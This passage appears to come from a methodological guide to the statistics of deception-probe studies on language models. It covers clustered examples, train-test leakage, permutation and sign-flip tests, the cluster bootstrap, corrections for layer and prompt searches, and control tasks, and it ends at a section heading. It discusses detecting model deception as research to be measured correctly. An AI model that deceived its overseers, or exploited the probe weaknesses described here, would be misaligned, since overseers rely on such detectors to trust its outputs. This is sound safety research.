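Miglani and colleagues scored 95 attempts at writing code, but these came from only 19 programming problems. Deception datasets are often built the same way. A researcher may write a true and a false version of each statement, add paraphrases, sample ten responses to one scenario, or score every token of a response. These practices increase the number of rows much more than the amount of evidence, since a deceptive response, for example, is one example of a lie however many tokens it has.

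Rows with a common origin form a cluster. If a cluster has rows in both the training set and the test set, the probe's score can be badly wrong. Even when the score is right, a test that treats related rows as independent can give a p-value that is far too small. Putting each cluster entirely in one set corrects the score, but the p-value needs a separate correction.

### Effective sample size

Suppose *n* rows fall into clusters of *m* rows each, and any two rows in the same cluster have correlation *r*. If the rows were independent, their average would have variance σ²/*n*. Because each row also covaries with the *m* − 1 others in its cluster, the variance is σ²(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average is therefore only as precise as one from

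*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent rows, which is the effective sample size. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, credits the denominator, known as the design effect, to the survey statistician Kish.

With 240 items in 12 clusters of 20 and *r* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 240 items give about as much information as 36 independent ones. The true standard error is √6.7 ≈ 2.6 times the one calculated by assuming independence. A one-sided test that assumes independence would therefore reject a true null hypothesis about 26% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Doubling each cluster to 40 items raises the effective sample size only from 36 to 38, and it can't exceed 12/0.3 = 40 however many items are added to these clusters. Doubling the number of clusters instead raises it to 72.

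A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for some data. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared standard errors with and without clustering on three language model benchmarks. The clustered error was 1.10 times the naive one on RACE-H, a reading test, and 3.05 times on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a design effect of 3.5 and a correlation of about 0.28.

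The formula applies to whatever the researcher averages, such as whether the probe classified each row correctly. It is also a reasonable guide for AUROC when all the rows in a cluster have the same label. When each cluster contains both labels, the correlation can make the estimate more precise. For example, if a probe scores everything about astronomy highly, it raises the scores of both "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and the increase cancels when the researcher compares the two. A permutation test that shuffles labels across all the rows would ignore this pairing and lose power.

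### Splitting by scenario

Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), in *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition*, measured the effect of dividing clusters between the training and test sets. They sampled ten answers to each question and trained detectors to recognize the incorrect ones. If each answer is independently assigned to the training set with probability 0.75, the probability that a question has answers in both sets is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or about 94%. A detector can then learn which questions the model tends to get wrong and recognize those questions in the test set.

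Splitting by answer raised the AUROC of two detectors by 0.024 to 0.133, depending on the model and dataset, compared with keeping all ten answers on one side of the split. The largest increase was for HARP, an existing detector, which rose from 0.677 to 0.810. Readers would have trouble spotting the problem in a published paper because both ways of splitting give training and test sets of almost the same size.

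Leakage can also lower a score. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts the model's memory. Each example came in two nearly identical versions with opposite labels. When a random split put one version in training and the other in the test set, the probe tended to give the test version the training version's label, which was wrong. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance, but rose to 0.56 when Yen kept both versions on the same side of the split. The same could happen with true and false versions of a statement.

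A train-test split may need to keep together larger groups than the examples that share a question. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) used a dataset with several questions about each scientist. One probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.904 with a random split and 0.765 when no scientist appeared in both the training and test sets, although the two procedures also differed in how they held out data. (The paper's text gives the lower figure as 0.730.) In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), which covers 1,138 financial questions about 278 documents, splitting by question instead of by document inflated AUROC by up to 0.03.

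Sometimes grouping makes almost no difference. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), grouped and ungrouped AUROCs agreed to within 0.003 for all five models. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) used probes to distinguish models trained on correct answers from models trained on wrong ones. Grouping by question lowered the AUROC by less than 0.007 for most models and by 0.019 at most. These probes were nearly perfect with or without grouping, so seeing the same question in training and testing could raise their AUROC only slightly.

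An average can stay nearly the same even when there is a problem in one domain. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) removed test cases that shared a rule with the training data, and the overall AUROC changed by only 0.006. But in one of the 19 domains it could check, the AUROC fell from 0.909 to 0.731, although only 31 cases were left there. Grouping related examples takes one line of code, so there is little reason to skip it. The same applies to transfer tests that reuse prompts, for which Zhang and colleagues held out half of the items.

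### Choosing what to shuffle

A permutation test on clustered data should shuffle the units that are exchangeable under the null hypothesis. These are the units whose labels could have come out differently without changing any others. If a coin toss decided whether a scenario's system prompt called for honesty or deception, and the researcher then sampled ten responses, all ten share one random assignment, so the test should shuffle their labels together. *GYROval* cites a similar principle from econometrics, that clustering depends on how researchers sampled the data and assigned the treatment, not just on whether rows are correlated.

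| How the labels arose | What to shuffle |
|---|---|
| Each scenario has one label, which all its responses share | Labels among whole scenarios |
| Each statement has a true and a false version | The two labels within each statement |
| The model lied in some responses to a scenario but not in others | Labels within each scenario |
| Each token takes the label of its response | Labels among responses or scenarios, moving all their tokens together |

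When the model lied in only some responses to a scenario, shuffling within the scenario tests whether the probe can tell a lie from an honest answer to the same prompt. A probe that only recognizes scenarios in which the model often lies will fail this test. Sharma and colleagues report a corresponding score, the within-question AUROC, which compares answers only with other answers to the same question. A detector that gives every answer to a question the same score gets a within-question AUROC of 0.5, even if its ordinary AUROC is high.

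The second row of the table can mislead when statements share a template. If a researcher builds 20 statements from one template about cities, and the false versions happen to name less familiar countries, all 20 differences may have the same sign for that reason alone. Swapping labels separately within each statement treats them as 20 independent pieces of evidence. To test whether the effect would hold for new templates, the researcher should swap the labels of all 20 statements together.

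### Sign-flip tests and the number of clusters

Swapping the labels of a whole cluster reverses the sign of its effect, which leads to a simple test for a frozen probe:

1. Compute one effect per cluster, such as the average score of its deceptive responses minus that of its honest ones.
2. Average the effects over the clusters.
3. Recompute the average for every combination of signs. With *k* clusters there are 2^*k* combinations.
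4. The one-sided p-value is the share of combinations whose average is at least as large as the real one.

The test assumes that the clusters are independent and that, under the null hypothesis, each cluster's effect is as likely to be +*x* as −*x*. Random assignment of labels within clusters guarantees this symmetry. Without random assignment, the symmetry may still hold approximately. *Randomization Inference* (2024) shows that if each cluster's estimate is roughly normal around zero, the type I error rate approaches its nominal level as the clusters grow, even if there are only a few clusters and some are noisier than others.

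Cai, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implementation of Approximate Randomization Tests in Linear Models*, recommend the method for as few as five clusters. But five clusters allow only 32 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/32, or 0.031, and a two-sided test can't reach 0.05. If the probe is refitted after every flip, the smallest one-sided p-value rises to 1/16, or 0.063, because reversing all the labels also reverses the probe and gives the same AUROC. Twelve clusters allow 4,096 combinations.

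If each scenario has only one label, the researcher can't compute a difference within it and has to shuffle labels among scenarios. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) notes that the number of possible reassignments is the number of ways to choose the treated clusters, which here are the deceptive scenarios. With three deceptive and three honest scenarios, as with the six responses in the previous section, the p-value can't fall below 0.05, even if the researcher samples 1,000 responses to each scenario.

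### The cluster bootstrap

A confidence interval also has to account for the clusters. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of how models defend against scams, has 20 families of scenarios with several variants each. To compute an interval, the researchers drew 20 families at random with replacement, kept every variant of each family they drew, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) also resamples whole scenarios in its preregistered deception experiments. If a researcher also refits the probe in each resample, all copies of a family must stay on the same side of the train-test split.

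How much wider the interval becomes depends on the data. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) compared language models on 1,200 pairs of research proposals in 200 clusters of six. Resampling clusters instead of pairs made the intervals 11–27% wider and left the ranking of the models unchanged. Yen had 67 positive examples from 63 people, so few examples shared a person and the correction barely changed the interval, from 0.863–0.940 to 0.866–0.939.

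The cluster bootstrap is unreliable with few clusters. For an average of 12 normally distributed cluster values, a nominal 95% interval misses the true value about 9% of the time. *GYROval* similarly reports type I error rates of 8–12% for nominal 5% tests with 11 to 20 clusters, and cites a recommended minimum of about 50 clusters. In simulations with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that only a Bayesian model of the clustering had the right coverage at every sample size. With a dozen scenarios, a sign-flip test is usually the safer choice for a p-value.

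### A study whose conclusions changed

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, analyses the same experiment both ways. The experiment tests whether Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, uses its representations of demographic groups when it answers survey questions as a member of one. Although the study is not about deception, it has the same statistical problem as a deception study with 12 scenarios, 20 responses to each and a search for the best layer.

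Robbani first searched the model for places where the distances between groups' activations match the differences between those groups' real answers in Pew surveys. Robbani calls this match fidelity, and it reached a correlation of 0.63 after correction for the search. To test whether the model uses this information, Robbani took 12 pairs of groups for each of six combinations of attributes, such as age and party. For each pair, Robbani chose the 20 questions on which the two groups disagreed most, which gave 240 items per combination.

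In each item, the model answered as one of a pair of groups, and Robbani replaced the activations at the words stating that identity with activations from the other group. If the model uses the identity information in those activations, its answers should move towards the second group's real answers. Robbani repeated this at each of 32 layers, with a randomly chosen layer as the control. The 240 items cover 12 pairs, with 20 questions each. Questions about the same pair share the same two identities and any quirks in how the model handles them, so the items form 12 clusters.

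The table gives one-sided p-values. Those for the best layer already allow for the search over 32 layers.

| Attributes | Best layer, flipping single items | Best layer, flipping whole pairs | Layer 11, flipping whole pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and ideology | 0.0005 | 0.066 | 0.0020 |
| Race and religion | 0.0005 | 0.122 | 0.27 |
| Age and party | 0.015 | 0.266 | 0.022 |
| Religion and party | 0.036 | 0.210 | 0.15 |
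| Education and income | 0.143 | 0.822 | 0.23 |
| Race and party | 0.177 | 0.524 | 0.11 |

When the test treats items as independent, four of the six combinations have a significant layer, and two of those four have the smallest p-value possible with 2,000 shuffles. None is significant when the test flips whole pairs instead. The best layer also changes for four of the six combinations, moving from layer 1 to layer 8 for race and religion.

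One result remained significant after correction. For race and ideology, the test at layer 11 gave *p* = 0.0020, below the threshold of 0.0042 for the 12 tests Robbani ran at fixed layers. Robbani had singled out layer 11 in the fidelity analysis, before running the layer search, so this test needs no correction for the 32 layers searched. Race and ideology has one of the lowest fidelities, 0.30, while the combination with the highest, age and party, has no effect that remains significant after correction. An earlier experiment on three combinations had suggested that the model uses the information more where fidelity is higher, but Robbani dropped that idea.

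The correlation between items from the same pair was probably modest. For race and ideology at layer 11, the *t* statistic (the average effect divided by its standard error) was 4.55 over items and 3.22 over pairs. The squared ratio gives a design effect of about 2, so *r* was about 0.05 and the 240 items carried about as much information as 120 independent ones. The rest of the change in the p-value comes from having only 12 pairs. With so few values, chance produces large *t* statistics more often, and choosing the best of 32 layers makes a large one more likely still. A p-value of 0.066 is therefore weak evidence that the effect is absent, and Robbani concludes that follow-up work needs more pairs rather than more questions.

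### Does clustering discard data?

When 240 measurements are reduced to 12 averages, every measurement still counts, because averaging 20 questions makes each pair's effect more precise. Miller calculates how much repeated answers help in an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the overall score by a third, and six cut it by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining variance comes from the choice of questions.

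With many clusters, using clustered standard errors makes little difference if the data are in fact independent. Miller describes the clustered standard error as a "sliding scale", which matches the ordinary one when rows within a cluster are uncorrelated. With few clusters, the test requires a larger *t* statistic even if the data are independent, because the researcher has to estimate the noise from few values. For a single one-sided test at the 5% level, the threshold is about 1.80 with 12 clusters and 2.13 with five, instead of 1.65.

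The objection holds if a researcher only wants to know how a frozen probe performs on new responses to the same 12 scenarios. The relevant sample size is then the number of responses. Claims that a probe detects deception are almost never that narrow, and for the broader claim it is better to use more scenarios with fewer responses each. At *r* = 0.3, 240 responses spread over 120 scenarios give about as much information as 185 independent ones, compared with 36 when they come from 12 scenarios.

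## Searching over layers and settings

A researcher can train a probe on each layer of a 32-layer language model, and many papers report the best one. Suppose the activations carry no information about deception and the researcher tests each layer's probe at the 5% level. If the layers' scores were independent, the probability of at least one significant result would be 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

Searching over layers also inflates the best score. The largest of 32 independent normal values is on average 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. With 50 test examples per class, the standard deviation is 0.058, so the expected AUROC at the best layer is 0.5 + 2.07 × 0.058, or about 0.62. This is higher than the 0.60 at which a single fixed probe becomes significant. For the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the probability of a false finding rises to 98% and the expected best AUROC to 0.64.

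A larger test set reduces the inflation of the best score but not the number of false findings. With 500 examples per class, the best of 32 useless layers would score only 0.54 on average. The chance that at least one layer passes its own 5% test would still be 81%, because the significance threshold falls along with the noise.

### Correlated layers

Real layers are not independent. Each layer adds an update to the activation it receives, so neighbouring activations are similar, and the researcher scores all the probes on the same examples. If the layers' scores were perfectly correlated, searching them would do no harm at all. If every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.75, the best of 32 useless probes would have an expected AUROC of 0.56, and at least one would be significant about 25% of the time. (In practice the correlation falls with the distance between layers, so these figures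 are only a rough guide.)

Correlation between layers also makes chance peaks look convincing, because a layer that scores too high by luck tends to have neighbours that do the same. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) argues that choosing the layer inflated its scores only slightly, since the partial correlations for the top three candidate layers differed by less than 0.015, but scores around a chance peak could be just as close. The study's separate test split provides better evidence, with scores that differed from the validation scores by 4.3% on average and 14.1% at most, and were lower for nine of the 12 models.

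Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much choosing a layer on test data raises the reported score, using models of the brain's electrical activity. In 36 combinations of model and dataset, they compared the best test score at any layer with the test score at the layer that did best on validation data. The best test score was higher by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 at most. In nine combinations, the intermediate layer chosen on test data seemed to beat the model's output layer, but the one chosen on validation data did worse than the output layer. For one model on an Alzheimer's dataset, choosing on validation data turned an apparent advantage of 0.006 into a deficit of 0.139.

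The inflation can also be much smaller. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers per model, reports average differences of 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. The Alzheimer's test set contained recordings from four people, which may be why selection mattered so much there. Both studies' figures probably overstate the inflation somewhat, because the best test score can never be lower than the score at another layer, and because some of the difference arises when the layer chosen on validation data really is worse.

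### Choosing the layer on other data

The simplest remedy is to choose the layer using examples that don't count toward the final score. The researcher then tests only one probe, so the result needs no correction for the search. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data and takes the earliest layer with the highest AUROC before scoring the probe on the evaluation datasets.

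Researchers can use nested cross-validation when they have too little data to set aside a permanent test set. They hold out one part of the data, choose the layer by cross-validation within the rest, fit a probe at that layer on all of the rest, and score it on the held-out part. They repeat this with each part held out in turn, so the chosen layer may differ from one part to the next. The resulting score measures the performance of the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, rather than that of any particular layer. Related examples have to stay in the same part, as with any split.

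Choosing the layer on independent data keeps the test valid, but a bad choice can still hide a real effect. When von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt the Apollo instruction-pair probe, their usual validation procedure chose layer 4. The probe's AUROC on the comparison between the default assistant and a persona was 0.645 at layer 4 and 0.862 at layer 22. They therefore used role-play data to select the layer for their main results and reported layer 4 as a control. Validation data should resemble the setting where the probe has to work, which is difficult when nobody has examples of the deception that matters most.

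### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

A researcher who wants to use all the data for testing can instead correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number, so with 32 layers each p-value has to be at most 0.05/32, or 0.0016. The probability of at least one false finding (the family-wise error rate) can't exceed the sum of the tests' individual error rates, so it stays at or below 0.05 whether or not the layers are correlated. When the layers are strongly correlated, the correction is stricter than necessary, and *Multiple comparison correction methods for whole-body magnetic resonance imaging* warns that it can remove real signals. With 50 examples per class, the correction raises the AUROC needed for significance from about 0.60 to 0.67.

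Holm's method controls the same error rate and rejects at least as many null hypotheses. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/*m*, the second with 0.05/(*m* − 1), and so on, rejecting null hypotheses until a p-value exceeds its threshold.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. It compares the *k*-th smallest of the *m* p-values with 0.05*k*/*m*, finds the largest p-value at or below its threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. The method is guaranteed to control the false discovery rate when the tests are independent, and under many kinds of positive correlation. The table applies the three methods to four p-values.

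| P-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

One finding is significant under Bonferroni, two under Holm and three under Benjamini-Hochberg. For a claim about only the best layer, Holm has no advantage over Bonferroni, because both compare the smallest p-value with the same threshold. Holm helps when a researcher wants to make separate claims about several layers, models or datasets.

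Benjamini-Hochberg suits longer lists of tests in which a few errors are tolerable. Jeon and colleagues tested whether pretraining improved results for 30 pairs of model and dataset. Nine of the 95% intervals excluded zero before correction, and five results remained afterward. The method is less suitable for a claim about one item in the list, such as "deception first becomes detectable at layer 9". Even if only 5% of the significant layers are false findings, layer 9 could be one of them.

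A strong effect measured on enough data stays significant even under the strictest correction. The weakest main result in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) was an AUROC of 0.686 on 423 examples, the best of up to 49 layers. Its p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹³, far below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.001. The study also tested probes on new domains and picked the best layer separately for each one. This inflates the scores, so it can't explain the study's claim that some of them were poor.

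### The max-statistic test

Bonferroni ignores how similar the layers are. The max-statistic test takes the similarity into account by repeating the search in every shuffle:

1. Score the probes at all layers with the real labels, and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels once, and use the same shuffled labels at every layer.
3. Repeat any fitting that used the labels, and record the best score across the layers.
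4. Do this many times, and compute the p-value as in an ordinary permutation test, but from the best scores.

A small example shows the difference from Bonferroni. Suppose responses A to D are deceptive, E to H are honest, and frozen probes at three neighbouring layers rank all eight as follows.

| Layer | Ranking, highest score first | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A E B C D F G H | 13/16 = 0.81 |
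| 11 | A B E C D F G H | 14/16 = 0.88 |
| 12 | A B C E D F G H | 15/16 = 0.94 |

There are 70 ways to label four of the eight responses as deceptive. At layer 12, two of them give an AUROC of at least 15/16, the real labelling and the one that calls A, B, C and E deceptive. A researcher who had chosen layer 12 in advance would have a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029. The Bonferroni correction multiplies this by three, giving 0.086.

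For the max-statistic test, the researcher counts the labellings that reach 15/16 at any of the three layers. Layer 12 reaches it under two labellings, including the one where A, B, C and E are deceptive. Layers 10 and 11 also reach it under that labelling, and both add the one where A, B, D and E are deceptive. That makes three labellings, so the p-value is 3/70, or 0.043. The correction is milder than Bonferroni's because the layers rank the responses similarly and tend to do well under the same labellings.

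The method comes from brain imaging, where researchers test thousands of locations in a scan and neighbouring locations are strongly correlated. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) is a widely used introduction, and it credits a 1996 paper by Holmes and colleagues with bringing permutation tests to the field. As *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains, a set of tests contains a false finding only if the largest statistic exceeds the threshold, so the distribution of the maximum is enough to control the family-wise error rate. Researchers permute whole images to preserve the correlation between locations. The equivalent for a probe is to use the same shuffle at every layer. Shuffling each layer separately would destroy the correlation between layers, make the best shuffled score too high on average, and reduce the test's power.

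Comparing each layer's score with the 95th percentile of the best shuffled scores also shows which layers are significant. This works best when chance scores vary by about the same amount at every layer. If one layer is much noisier than the others, most of the best shuffled scores will come from it, which raises the threshold for every layer. Subtracting the mean of a layer's shuffled scores from each of its scores, then dividing by their standard deviation, fixes this.

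The max-statistic test corrects the p-value for the search, but not the score. In the example above, the AUROC of 0.94 is still the best of three, so it is probably too high. Robbani used the test for a search over 1,089 locations but still reported held-out scores as the main results.

A researcher can also avoid the search by combining the layers into a single statistic. Braun tests a statistic, chosen in advance, that is based on the whole profile of accuracy across layers, so the test needs no correction for selecting the best layer. Such a test has good power if the signal has the expected profile, but it can miss a strong signal confined to one or two layers.

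### Comparing a best score with an average

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the medical question-answering study discussed earlier, shows how a shuffled baseline can mislead after a layer search. The researchers trained probes at every second layer of four models and tested them on four writing styles. For each of the 16 model and style combinations, they reported the best layer's test score but compared it with the shuffled-label average across all layers, 0.488.

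Under the null hypothesis, the average score over layers stays close to 0.5 however many layers are tried, because lucky and unlucky layers cancel out, but the best score tends to rise as layers are added. Researchers therefore have to compare a best-layer score with the best-layer scores from shuffled runs. In the study, the 16 shuffled best-layer AUROCs ranged from 0.497 to 0.622 and averaged 0.557. This is close to the average of 0.57 that chance would produce for the best of 15 independent, uninformative layers tested on 100 correct and 100 incorrect examples.

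The highest shuffled score, 0.622, came from Gemma 3 4B on questions written in a patient's style, where the real labels gave 0.735. The margin is 0.113, whereas using the all-layer average would give 0.247. The margin is smaller on clinical notes, the hardest style, where the real-label probes averaged 0.631 on held-out facts and the shuffled ones 0.578. This margin is approximate because the two averages may come from different test sets. Sixteen shuffled scores from a few shuffled training runs can't give a useful p-value for any one combination, which would require the best-layer score from hundreds of shuffles.

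The choice of layer also affected the study's main comparison, which was between a change of style and a change of exam questions. Moving from textbook style to the other styles lowered the AUROC by 0.095 when the researchers chose the best layer for each style, by 0.080 when they used one layer per model, chosen for its average over all four styles, and by 0.160 when they chose the layer on textbook questions alone. Moving to a different set of exam questions lowered it by 0.21, with the layer chosen on textbook questions. When both drops are measured at textbook-chosen layers, the drop from new exam questions is only about 1.3 times the drop from a change of style. The researchers concluded that it was about twice as large, but they compared the 0.21 with the 0.095 measured at layers chosen separately for each style.

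### When does a signal first appear?

Some studies use a layer sweep to find where a property first becomes detectable. A common rule requires a score above the chance threshold at several consecutive layers, on the assumption that noise would rarely produce such a run. In *One Mistake, Three Layers*, Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested this rule on Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structure. They trained probes at each of its 48 blocks to find pockets, the parts of a protein where other molecules bind.

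To measure how often the rule finds a signal that isn't there, they shuffled the labels within each protein 100 times, using the same shuffle at every block. Each shuffle produced a full curve of chance scores. They checked each curve against thresholds computed from the other 99, so no curve influenced its own threshold. The table compares their results for four groups of proteins with the results expected if the layers were independent.

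| Consecutive blocks required | False signals in shuffled curves | Expected if blocks were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68–71% | 91% |
| 3 | 12–17% | 0.5% |
| 5 | 4–7% | Less than 0.01% |

Correlation between layers makes a false finding at any single layer less likely but a false run much more likely, because noise that pushes one block above the threshold tends to push the next few above it too. The rule requiring three blocks therefore gave false signals at two to three times the nominal 5% rate, while the rule requiring five was close to 5%. With only 100 curves per group, a true rate of 5% has a standard error of about two percentage points, so observed rates of 4–7% are consistent with it.

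This is also why the shuffles have to be the same at every layer. With separate shuffles, the chance curves would have almost no runs of three, and the faulty rule would seem very safe.

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also simulated a model with 65 stages in which a weak signal began at stage 20. With independent noise, the three-stage rule placed the start at stage 22. With a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring stages, it placed the start at stage 1. A five-stage rule then gave the correct stage, but its 95% interval ran from stage 0 to stage 22. A model whose layers are more strongly correlated would need a longer run, so researchers should calibrate the rule on shuffled curves from their own model. They could also require a single layer to exceed the max-statistic threshold, which keeps false signals to 5% but tends to place the start of weak signals too late.

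Even with a calibrated rule, a weak signal can seem to start late, because it crosses the threshold later than a strong one that begins at the same layer. If a probe detects blatant lies from layer 8 and subtle ones from layer 14, the model may still represent both from layer 8. On the real protein data, pocket information was above the threshold at all 48 blocks in all four groups. The rule was therefore uninformative, since it put the first appearance at the first block every time.

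The study also compared how well the probes worked between each pair of the four groups, using three sets of features, for a total of 18 comparisons. The researchers decided to correct for all 18 before they saw the results. Nine comparisons remained significant under Holm's method, and in all nine the probes worked less well in the same group. One of the other comparisons had a p-value of 0.026 before correction and 0.23 after. Correcting only for the comparisons involving the group that differed would have been less strict, but choosing that set after seeing the results would have been another form of selection.

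### Prompts, tokens, penalties and signs

Researchers can vary more than the layer. A study that tries 32 layers, five ways of selecting tokens, four penalties on large weights and ten training prompts has 6,400 possible probes. Many of these will be nearly identical, but correcting only for the 32 layers may still be far too lenient. The max-statistic test can cover the whole search if each shuffle repeats every combination. If that takes too much compute, the researcher can make all the choices on validation data and score the final probe once on an untouched test set. A test set is no longer untouched if the researcher has seen its scores and then adjusted the prompt, even if the paper never mentions the earlier attempts.

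Choosing the sign of a probe after seeing the test data is a form of selection that is easy to miss. A researcher can turn an AUROC of 0.30 into 0.70 by reversing the probe, perhaps reasoning that it had learned an "honesty direction" instead of a deception direction. Allowing either sign doubles the type I error rate of a one-sided 5% test to 10%. With independent tests on 32 layers, it raises the probability of at least one false finding from 81% to 97%.

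The sign should come from the training labels. If the researcher would accept either direction, the test has to use the absolute distance from 0.5, in the shuffles as well as in the real data. *Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* makes the same point about brain images. In the example with eight responses, counting both directions would add the reverses of the first three labellings and double the p-value from 0.043 to 0.086.

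Reversing the sign may also fail on the next dataset. Another of the Apollo probes that von Klinski and colleagues rebuilt had AUROCs of 0.196, 0.655, 0.643, 0.000 and 0.956 on five tests. Reversing its sign would turn the 0.000 into 1.000 but the 0.956 into 0.044.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B to measure which settings matter most, varying the honest and dishonest system prompts, the set of facts, the tokens and the layer. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. In a repeat on Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0% and the layer 5.8%. The Gemma sweep covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, so a full sweep would probably give the layer a larger share. Even so, a researcher who tries many prompts and corrects only for the search over layers ignores the choice that affects the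 score most. Some of the variance due to prompts reflects real differences that would carry over to new data, and only the part due to noise inflates the best score.

They then compared two ways of choosing the prompts. The first was to pick the probe with the best average score on the 150 examples they had set aside from three datasets. This probe had a mean AUROC of 0.721 across all ten evaluation datasets, with those examples excluded, compared with 0.689 for the original Apollo prompts. The second used 16 probes trained with prompts about particular kinds of deception, such as bluffing or concealment. They reported the best probe's score on each dataset, which gave a mean of 0.797. They call this an oracle because choosing the best probe for a dataset requires labelled examples from it.

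The held-out gain of 0.032 is a fair estimate of what Natarajan and colleagues' selection procedure achieves. The oracle's gain of 0.108 combines real differences between prompts with luck. On the smallest dataset, with 27 deceptive and 27 honest examples, the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard deviation of 0.08, so the best of 16 probes could score well by luck. On each of the ten datasets, at least one specialized probe beat the original. That would happen about 55% of the time even if all 17 probes were equally good, because the best of the 16 specialized ones would beat the original on a given dataset with probability 16/17.

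Luck doesn't explain the whole gain. Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half at random ten times, chose the best specialized probe on one half, and checked its rank on the other. It came first again in 45% of cases, compared with the 6.25% expected by chance. The correlation between the rankings on the two halves was 0.99 on one dataset of instructed deception, but only 0.20 on a dataset where the model doubles down on its lies. Ranks don't measure the size of the gain, but the chosen probe's AUROC on the second half would estimate it without the selection bias.

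They also ran a test in which they matched probes to datasets in advance. They generated a synthetic dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception and checked whether the probe trained for that kind did well on it. The matched probe ranked in the top three on eight of the 16 datasets, where chance would give three, and beat the original probe on 12. Matching a probe to a known kind of deception therefore seems to help, but these results do not show that the full gain of 0.108 is achievable on the ten original datasets.

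## Selectivity: control tasks, random networks and random directions

Correcting for a search over layers or prompts rules out luck as an explanation for a probe's score, but it doesn't show how much of the score reflects the model and how much reflects what the probe can learn by itself. A flexible classifier with enough labelled examples may learn a task that the model never represented in any useful form. Researchers try to measure the probe's own contribution with baselines that keep most of the experiment but remove the property of interest, though some of these baselines test much less than they seem to.

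### The original control task

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed the idea for claims about grammar. Their probes used activations from ELMo, an early language model, to predict each word's part of speech from a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. For example, "river" might be tagged as a past-tense verb in every sentence.

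These tags are unrelated to grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. It can still predict the tags on new text because most words in the test set also appear in the training set. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
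|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe beats the linear one by 0.1 points on the real task, but it can memorize arbitrary tags for most of the vocabulary. Its high accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo represents parts of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer improved selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain a probe, did not reliably improve it.

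Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's small advantage in accuracy may come from making word identity easier to read.

Researchers still use the method for properties of words. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) applied it to 12 linguistic concepts in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. When the probe had to predict a statistic of a two-word sequence, they assigned random labels to word pairs instead of single words, because the label has to belong to whatever unit the probe could memorize.

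### Why random labels on responses test nothing

Deception datasets usually label whole responses, and each response normally appears only once. If a researcher labels each response by coin toss, no probe can predict the labels of held-out responses, so the control AUROC averages 0.5 for both a linear probe and a huge neural network, regardless of how much either can memorize.

Selectivity is then the real AUROC minus 0.5, plus noise. With 20 test responses per class, the AUROC of one control run has a standard deviation of 0.09, so subtracting it makes the result less precise. The control run is a single shuffle from a permutation test, and the full test is much more informative because it uses many shuffles.

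Barez and colleagues recommend that probing studies report control-task baselines, and describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs. For deception data, the control task must also meet a condition that Hewitt and Liang included in their version, that each random label is a fixed function of something that recurs in the test data.

### A control that works: random labels for scenarios

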